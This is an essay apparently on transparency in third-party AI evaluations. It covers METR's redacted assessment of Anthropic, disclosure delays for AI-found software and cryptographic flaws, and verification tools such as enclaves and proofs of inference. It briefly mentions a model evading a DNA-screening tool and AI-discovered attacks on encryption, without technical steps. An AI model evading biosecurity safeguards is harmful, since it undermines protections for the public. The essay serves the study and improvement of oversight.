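METR had better terms for the November assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Even so, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

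The difference in access probably explains much of this. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that for the November assessment, METR spent 12 August to 29 October questioning the company's researchers and studying its internal figures, including training measurements and the test scores of unreleased models. An evaluator with that kind of access will learn more that a company wants to keep private. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's good faith, and an overseer that insisted on none might get much less access.

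To explain the gaps, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and described other significant redactions where they occurred. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. The public version of the November assessment falls well short of this standard. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders might have interpreted it differently, but they couldn't see it. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

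Many people relied on it anyway. The assessment persuaded many of them that very powerful AI would arrive sooner, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A company can also hide information by choosing a vague phrase. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

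METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

The arithmetic supports METR. The factor says how much research gets done in a given time compared with the earlier pace, so a higher factor means that the same work takes less time:

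| Factor | Time needed for a year's research at the earlier pace | Does "not yet by a factor of 2" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 months | Yes |
| 1.5 | 8 months | Yes |
| 1.97 | 6.09 months | Yes |
| 2 | 6 months | No |

A year's work would take about three days longer with a 1.97-fold speedup than with a 2-fold one, and nearly four months longer with a 1.2-fold speedup than with a 1.97-fold one. The public wording excluded a result almost the same as Anthropic's estimate but allowed others very different from it.

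The wording also hid the uncertainty. If the true factor followed a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that it exceeded 2 would be 44%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, but even if the centre were lowered to 1.9, the chance would be 31%. The standard deviation is an assumption, but not an unreasonably large one. In November, METR's main estimate of a related quantity, how much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising than before, was about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

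METR's verdict on the same section would have surprised readers of the public wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the meantime, the public wording had reached investors through reports such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which repeated that Anthropic didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

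It is hard to find a good reason for withholding the fuller statement. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a company's research is going almost twice as fast as it otherwise would. A competitor might find the number interesting but couldn't copy a method from it. Anthropic also later let METR publish a conclusion of "around twice the rate" for the pace of model improvement. This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose its words to look better, since someone who believed the estimate was too high could honestly have written "not yet". But the public couldn't judge that decision until a reviewer who had seen both versions pointed out the difference, almost three months later.

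### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tried to get the evidence missing from METR's November assessment. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted text and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December.

*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's reply, described the omitted information as "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic would provide neither the unredacted report nor the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's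 conclusions.

The commercial reason concerns only Anthropic's interests, but the argument about other developers is partly about safety. Anthropic's chief executive has called on the industry to slow down and wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. If faster progress is dangerous, a method for speeding it up is arguably dangerous too. But a company that only wanted to keep its lead would give the same reason, and Anthropic still uses the methods itself.

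Even if the safety argument is right, it doesn't justify refusing the committee completely. Members of Parliament don't train AI models, so the danger would come only from a leak. Commons committees can take evidence in private. Anthropic could have let a few members or a technical adviser read the evidence in a secure room. It could also have asked AISI to read the redacted passages and advise the committee on whether they supported METR's conclusions. White mentioned Anthropic's partnership with AISI on model safety but didn't offer either arrangement.

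Safety groups and rights groups have reason to support the committee. The missing evidence concerns how quickly AI is speeding up its own development, which matters both to people worried about losing control of AI and to a civil-liberties group that distrusts companies.

### Bargaining over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

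The companies feared that an evaluator's staff could take trade secrets to a rival, which is understandable when METR works at both companies. They discussed having employees observe the embedded teams at work, and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an observer could also discourage employees from speaking frankly, so the evaluator would learn less.

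Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. The November assessment is a clear example because the scores and training metrics that show how fast a company is improving are also what its competitors would most like to see. Both companies may soon go public at enormous valuations, which gives them another reason to care about what evaluators publish.

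OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, announced in November, is a fairly good compromise on paper. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the whole text.

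The rule for employee interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken, but it also lets the company block a true statement that only the employee can support. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that Apollo had heard something important but not what it was.

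The agreements compare as follows:

| Publication | What the company could do to the evaluator's text | What the evaluator could tell or told readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's sabotage review, October 2025 | Review it before publication | The company made no changes |
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Withhold non-public facts or leave silently, but not approve the final text | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
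| METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit it | The company had the chance to edit it |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | The company removed nothing, and METR made minor changes |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence is missing, with a table of what METR couldn't discuss |
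| Apollo's reports on OpenAI, forthcoming | Request redactions and decline to attest to interviews | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which attestations OpenAI declined |

An overseer negotiating access should concentrate on the last column, because an evaluator with a firm right to describe what is missing can at least warn readers, whether or not the company can veto the review. A company with a veto may never use it, as in October, and a company without one can still remove most of the evidence.

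### Rules an overseer could adopt

A company can currently set much of its own redaction policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the recent changes to the company's safety policy, and Anthropic could presumably change it again. An overseer could instead write the following four rules into each access agreement before seeing anything confidential.

The company would mark each redaction where it occurs and give a reason from a short list, such as danger to the public, commercial secrecy, personal privacy or a legal duty. "Confidential" wouldn't be enough as a reason. The company would label danger and commercial secrecy separately, even if both applied to the same passage. The rule would also cover evidence that the company leaves out and passages that it rewords, since neither leaves a black bar on the page.

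Labeling each redaction as safety-related or commercial would help because the two call for different treatment. If a passage is dangerous, the overseer should look for a safe way to summarize it and a few vetted people to read the original. If it is commercially sensitive, the overseer can often negotiate a less precise disclosure, such as a range instead of an exact figure. If a commercial redaction removes the main support for a conclusion about public safety, the company should have to explain why even a less precise version cannot be published.

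**A redaction summary that the company can't edit.** The evaluator would put this at the top of the report. It would state what powers the company had over the text, how much it removed on each ground, and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material as a whole. For a project with several companies, it would also give the number that started. A log of the individual redactions could follow. The log below is for an imaginary report:

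| Material removed or changed | Ground claimed | Effect on the conclusions | What readers get instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages on how a model evaded a DNA-screening tool | Danger | Small | The success rate, and a statement that the toolmaker has the details |
| A chart of unreleased models' scores | Commercial | Large | The overall trend as a range, with its uncertainty |
| The names of three engineers | Privacy | None | Their job titles |
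| A sentence in which the company doubts its own estimate | Commercial | Large | The original sentence, because the ground doesn't fit |

A second reader with no stake, someone other than the company and the evaluator, would read both versions and publish an opinion on the redactions, using METR's four criteria. METR did this for Anthropic's report in October 2025. Nobody appears to have done it for METR's own assessment in November 2026, when METR had reason to want both a fuller report and a good relationship with the company. Anthropic's August report includes a review in which the company's own model, Claude, examined its misalignment assessment. That might catch mistakes, but it isn't independent.

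A few days in a secure room could be enough for the second reader to compare the two versions of a report without keeping copies, which limits the risk of a leak. The reader should have no income from the developer or its competitors, and enough technical knowledge to tell a trade secret from an ordinary fact. If the reader finds a redaction unjustified, somebody must have the authority to settle the dispute. Who that is depends on how the oversight body is set up.

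**A finding should not be cut because it is unfavourable to the company.** SecureBio's rules and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already prohibit this, but the rule is hard to enforce because a company can nearly always offer a commercial reason as well. A second reader could ask whether the company would have objected to publishing the same kind of fact if it had been flattering. For example, a company that advertises a 95% refusal rate for one model can't fairly call a 66% rate for the next one a trade secret.

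## Deciding when to publish

Many redactions don't need to be permanent. An evaluator can withhold a detail, such as the name of the DNA-screening tool that GPT-5.6 Sol evaded, and promise to publish it on a set date. This gives biosecurity groups time to reduce the danger and still gives open-source advocates the information eventually. Without a set date, a company could keep postponing publication, which would have much the same effect as refusing it.

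### How software flaws become public

Computer-security researchers have long used delays of this kind, which they call coordinated disclosure:

1. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. She says at the start when she will publish.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, and neither side discusses it in public. If several products have the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University tells the other makers.
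3. The maker releases the fix, and users get some time to install it.
4. The researcher publishes the details when the deadline arrives, even if the maker never produced a fix.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details. If the fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days. It may extend the 90 days by up to 14 if a fix is almost ready, and it cuts them to seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

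Advocates of openness can tolerate this secrecy because it has a deadline. Otherwise, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it. Once the deadline passes, the researcher can publish without getting the company's permission or proving that it is stalling.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the company notified, the product affected and the deadline about a week after each report, but not the technical details. Evaluators could do the same when they report a weak safeguard. A rights group would then know that a developer had until, say, 1 March to fix something, and whom to ask if nothing appeared by then.

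According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), AI models now find so many bugs that the people who check and repair them struggle to keep up, which is a reason to set longer deadlines. But other people are using models to look for the same bugs. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else finds a particular flaw, the chance that somebody has found it is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. A long delay can easily leave the public unaware of a flaw that others have already found.

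### When there is nothing to patch

Coordinated disclosure suits the DNA-screening tool because the toolmaker can update its software before publication. It doesn't suit a transcript that explains which mutations would make a virus more dangerous, because publishing that after 90 days would be just as hazardous as publishing it immediately.

A disclosure deadline like Project Zero's is too short for developing a vaccine. Regulators first approved a fully trialled COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even that target is longer than Project Zero's deadline, and it leaves out most of the time needed to make and deliver the doses.

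Fixed dates are still useful for biology. The evaluator can publish on a fixed schedule that the capability exists, how well the safeguards work and whom it has told. For the method itself, it can set a date for an independent review of whether the danger remains, rather than for its publication. As open-source advocates will point out, a review is a weaker promise than publication because the reviewer can renew the secrecy every time.

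### The precedent of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI delayed GPT-2 over the danger of mass-produced fake text, which also had no patch. It released the model in four sizes between February and November, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion. It used the time to look for misuse and to let outside researchers study the larger versions.

OpenAI described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) and an accompanying announcement. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next-largest model. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest model's output about 95% of the time, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

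Some people have concluded from that last finding that the delay worked, and others that OpenAI had overestimated the danger. Fake text is hard to spot in any case. The experiment did show that a delay can produce useful research if somebody has the access and time to do it. It also showed how little control one company has over the schedule, since the two students at Brown University published their own version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the largest model. OpenAI decided the timing of each stage as it went along, so critics had no schedule to hold it to.

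### Four delays in 2026

Four cases from 2026 differ in almost everything that affects whether a delay is worthwhile.

| Case | What stayed private | Who had it early | How long | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model | Selected organisations that defend important software | About nine weeks, until a similar model with safeguards came out | Defenders reported many more flaws, and outsiders argued about how much the model had helped |
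| HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | An attack and the code for it | HAWK's designers, US officials and industry partners | Four to eight weeks | The designers withdrew HAWK the next day |
| PHP, a programming language | Two critical flaws | The researchers who found them and the people preparing fixes | Until the fixes on 21 October, though word leaked earlier | Some large websites limited access, but no mass attacks had emerged five days later |
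| Lattice cryptography | Four research papers | Some independent cryptographers and the US government | 14 days | Days of rumour, then an expert assessment on the day of publication |

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the accompanying Project Glasswing as a "differential access program" for a few major technology companies. Participants could use the model to search their own software for flaws, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

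Whether the restriction was justified depends partly on how dangerous the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and distinguished finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to attack through that flaw.

The evidence on exploits supports Anthropic. On an Epoch AI index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. If the trend had continued, leading models would have reached that level around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also two to three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest competitor was smaller. Either way, nine weeks is a plausible length for a head start, since it ended before most rivals were likely to catch up.

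The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Defenders were clearly using the time, but they also had far more money to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is unclear, although the model raised fewer false alarms than earlier ones and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

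Most of Glasswing's benefit may have come from the credits, and Anthropic might have been able to produce much of it with an older model that anyone could use. That wouldn't make the restriction a mistake, since Anthropic restricted the model because of its skill at exploits.

The restriction also made Anthropic's claims difficult to check. A sceptic quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Some people who thought it no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of an early version, much weaker than the one Glasswing's participants received. The UK's AISI tested the later version, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A developer that restricts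 a model could avoid much of this confusion by giving an independent tester the final version in advance and letting the tester publish its results on the day of the announcement.

### An attack on a system nobody used

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, the kind of tool a web browser uses to check that it has reached a genuine site. It was a candidate for a US standard that would resist future quantum computers. Working with one Anthropic researcher, the AI model Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that makes its keys much easier to recover. For the smallest version, the expected work falls from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. That version exists only as a practice target, and the larger ones remain impractical to attack.

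Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered almost no one. Delaying publication was mainly useful for getting the result right. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, so they had weeks to check the mathematics. It published the attack on 28 July, alongside a notice on the standards agency's public mailing list. The released code works only on the practice version, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, because the obvious repairs would have made it uncompetitive.

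A much longer delay would probably not have kept the attack secret. *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026) reports that another researcher had used GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack by a different route, described in a draft dated 17 July. Qtonic sells help with moving to new encryption, so it has an interest in making such attacks sound common. But Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, supports the general point. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and later that week a human reached results similar to the model's.

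### When word gets out early

Two flaws in PHP mattered far more because it runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass attacks.

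This hardly counts as a success for secrecy, since website owners took defensive measures because they had heard about the danger. The leak seems to have helped some defenders as well as threatening them. Anyone who arranges a delay should therefore have a notice ready, in case the news gets out, that tells users what to switch off or restrict. Releasing a fix also reveals much of the flaw. Researchers used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's fixes into working attacks, so the extra 30 days for installing a fix may give much less protection than they once did.

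The lattice papers instead leaked through hints. Lattice problems are the mathematical basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic shared drafts with cryptographers and the government on 16 November. *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, in The Information, describes vague posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. By the last weekend of November, people were speculating that an AI company had broken RSA, an encryption method used across the internet. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday.

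The papers Anthropic published that evening turned out to have nothing to do with RSA. They describe a quantum attack that would matter if engineers scaled the standards up in a particular way. *CIRG's Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains that against the standards as people use them, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

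The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reports that the papers came with computer-checked proofs. Readers still needed the panel to explain what the proofs meant for real systems. Publication also lets many more people look for consequences and improvements. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the papers so that outside researchers could check the work. Such checking can be fast. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that eight days after a lattice paper claimed a quantum attack in 2024, two researchers independently found a critical mistake in it.

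The panel, CIRG, has 21 members and says it advises on how to disclose a break in encryption. Its assessment is a good model for other fields, but the arrangement was improvised. Steve Weis, who announced the panel, works at Anthropic but said the panel was independent of the company. At launch, the panel's website didn't explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The panel also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. That request deserves more attention than it got, because a company that publishes only its successful attacks gives a distorted picture of which systems are safe.

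Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Giving experts two weeks to read four difficult papers was reasonable. But once the rumours had spread, Anthropic could have said that the papers were theoretical and would appear on Monday, without revealing how the attack worked.

### A weakness that officials won't name

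The rumours may have mixed up two discoveries. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had told the government promptly and were consulting it on what to disclose and when.

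This is the situation Anthropic raised in July when it asked what researchers should do about an attack with immediate consequences. The new standards don't share the weaknesses, but installing them everywhere takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The new standards also can't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt once it learns how.

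Withholding the method seems right for now, and the warning gives organisations a reason to hurry. The problem is that neither the agencies nor the companies have announced a date for publication or even for a review. If two American companies found the weaknesses independently, a foreign laboratory could well find them too. A civil-liberties group has another reason to want a date. The NSA protects American networks but also collects foreign intelligence, so it could benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. Nothing suggests that it has delayed publication for this reason, but it shouldn't be the only body that decides when the delay ends.

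### Rules for setting, extending and ending a delay

The length of a delay should depend mostly on how long the repair takes. Even a frightening flaw needs only a short delay if it can be fixed quickly. The periods below are starting points that an overseer could adjust.

| Finding | What the delay is for | When to announce that it exists | When to publish the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak safeguard on a model that the developer hosts | The developer fixes it for all users | Within a week | After 30 days |
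| A flaw in installed software | The maker writes a fix and users install it | Within a week | After 90 days, or up to 30 days later if the fix arrives in time |
| A flaw in a design that nobody uses yet | The designers check the result | Together with the details | After a few weeks |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Users move to something safer | As soon as users can act on the warning | On a date tied to the move, with a review every six months |
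| A method for making a pathogen more dangerous | Researchers develop a defence | Usually within 90 days, in general terms | No automatic date, but an independent review every year |

Before a delay begins, whoever asks for it should write down what they want to withhold, what harm it could do, who is working to reduce that harm, and when the delay will end. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed report, to prove later that nobody has changed it. If nobody is working on a defence, the overseer should judge the request as one for indefinite secrecy.

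A developer that wants an extension should apply before the deadline, show what it has done so far and propose a new date. Someone outside the company should decide, and the public should learn that the deadline moved and how many times it has moved before. For a flaw that the developer can fix on its own servers, one extension of a few weeks ought to be enough. Volunteers who maintain free software may deserve more patience than a company that assigned too few engineers.

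A delay should end early if the repair is complete, attackers are already using the flaw, or someone else publishes it. A rumour is a reason to publish the prepared warning, but not a sufficient reason to release a dangerous method. Model weights shouldn't be released automatically on a set date, because they need a fresh worst-case test just before release.

When the date set for publication arrives, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants more secrecy, because they have read the material and their critics haven't. Critics can't prove that a document they have never seen is harmless. A developer who wants a delay should have to identify a specific harm that publication would still cause and explain how more time would reduce it. If the arguments for and against publishing the details of a software flaw are evenly balanced, the details should be published.

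Publishing by default when the evidence is unclear would be reckless for information about a dangerous pathogen, because publication is irreversible and defenders could miss a deadline because they ran out of money. The party that wants secrecy should still have to present evidence at every review, but a reasonable doubt about safety should be enough to restrict the method until the next one. If nobody presents a case, an independent specialist should read the material before anyone releases it, so that a dangerous method isn't published just because someone missed a review. To keep renewals from becoming automatic, the overseer could publish the reason for each one and, after the third, bring in a new reviewer who has no earlier decision to defend.

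## Confirming claims without revealing the evidence

A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may have to stay secret for years. Meanwhile, people outside the company have to trust others about what the secret report contains, whether customers are using the model that evaluators tested, and whether the evaluators drew the right conclusion. Cryptography and second opinions let outsiders check some of these claims without seeing the material. But each check confirms only a narrow claim, and a company could easily present it as confirming a broader one.

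### Publishing a fingerprint of a report

A developer can keep a report secret and still prove later that it hasn't changed the text. To do this, it publishes a hash of the report, which is a short code that a standard formula computes from the text. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same 64 characters, and changing a single comma gives completely different ones. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to a long and unpredictable file. When the developer reveals the report, to the public or only to a judge, anyone who has the text can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

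A short secret needs more protection because people can guess it. If the secret is a test score from 0 to 999, a reader can hash all 1,000 possible scores in well under a second and see which hash matches. So the developer attaches a long random number to the score before hashing it. If the random number has 128 binary digits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities for each score, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. The developer reveals the score and the random number together at the end. If it has lost the random number, nobody can check the score.

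Cryptographers call a published hash of a text a commitment. Once the developer reveals the text, the hash proves that the text existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since, but not that it is true, complete or the only version. A developer could write ten forecasts of a model's score, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the forecast that came true. An overseer could prevent this with a public register where a developer files one commitment for each report, with a date for revealing the text, and where everyone can see which texts it never revealed.

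Commitments also work for redacted reports. The developer hashes each paragraph separately, together with its own random number, and publishes the list of hashes. It can then show paragraph 12 to a parliamentary committee, which can confirm that the paragraph comes from the original report without seeing the rest. In California, where SB 53 makes companies keep unredacted documents for five years, a published hash would let an investigator confirm that a company had handed over the original document.

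### Running a hidden test on a hidden model

An evaluator who sends test questions to a company's model normally reveals them to the company. The questions may then end up in training data, and sharing hazardous biology questions is itself dangerous. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but then the company would have to give it the weights.

A secure enclave offers a way out. It is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders check which program will handle their data before they send any. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an evaluator can use an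 enclave together:

1. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud provider. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both check the attestation against the software they agreed to use.
3. The company sends in its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in its questions and the code that scores the answers. All of it travels encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. If a company wants to hide some lines, a program confirms that those lines use only basic operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
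5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. They used GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

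The first test with real secrets came in August 2026, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller models. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested it for harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

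This was real progress, but the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, acknowledge that rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Google also controlled the building, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's guarantee for the chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. An overseer could reduce most of these worries by insisting on another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

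Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add a public record. Their enclave hashes the model, test code and questions, and publishes a signed statement linking those hashes to the score. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, the software can check that the model's hash matches and attach the audit result to each answer. This could stop a company from passing an audit with one model and selling another.

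The prototype was slow and expensive because it used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave. Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which should largely solve this problem, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. For dangerous capabilities, a more important problem is that Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model, Llama 3.1, to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed version on the GPU scored 59%. The attestation for the lower score would be valid, but a reader who took it as the full model's score would underestimate what that model can do.

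The largest models still don't fit in an enclave, because they need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between those chips could leak details of the model. Enclaves also suit fixed lists of questions better than open-ended probing, because the company must approve new code each time an evaluator changes tools or methods. SecureBio, for example, could have run its niche-biology questions on GPT-5.6 Sol in an enclave.

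### Proving which model gave an answer

People who rely on an enclave have to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) applies this idea to language models, whose users can't tell whether an answer came from the model they asked or from a cheaper one substituted for it.

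*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes the two phases of Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve. First, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Then, for each request, the provider computes a proof that those weights produced the reply. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

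Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Generating a proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

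Proving every answer would take too much computing, but an overseer could check a sample. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests. The overseer sends 300 questions through ordinary accounts and asks for the proofs afterwards. There is about a 95% chance that at least one answer came from the cheaper model and so has no valid proof. At 80 times the normal computing per answer, the 300 proofs would need as much computing as 24,000 ordinary requests, which is very little for a service with millions of users. The overseer would have to treat a missing proof as a failed check, because otherwise the company could blame a technical fault each time.

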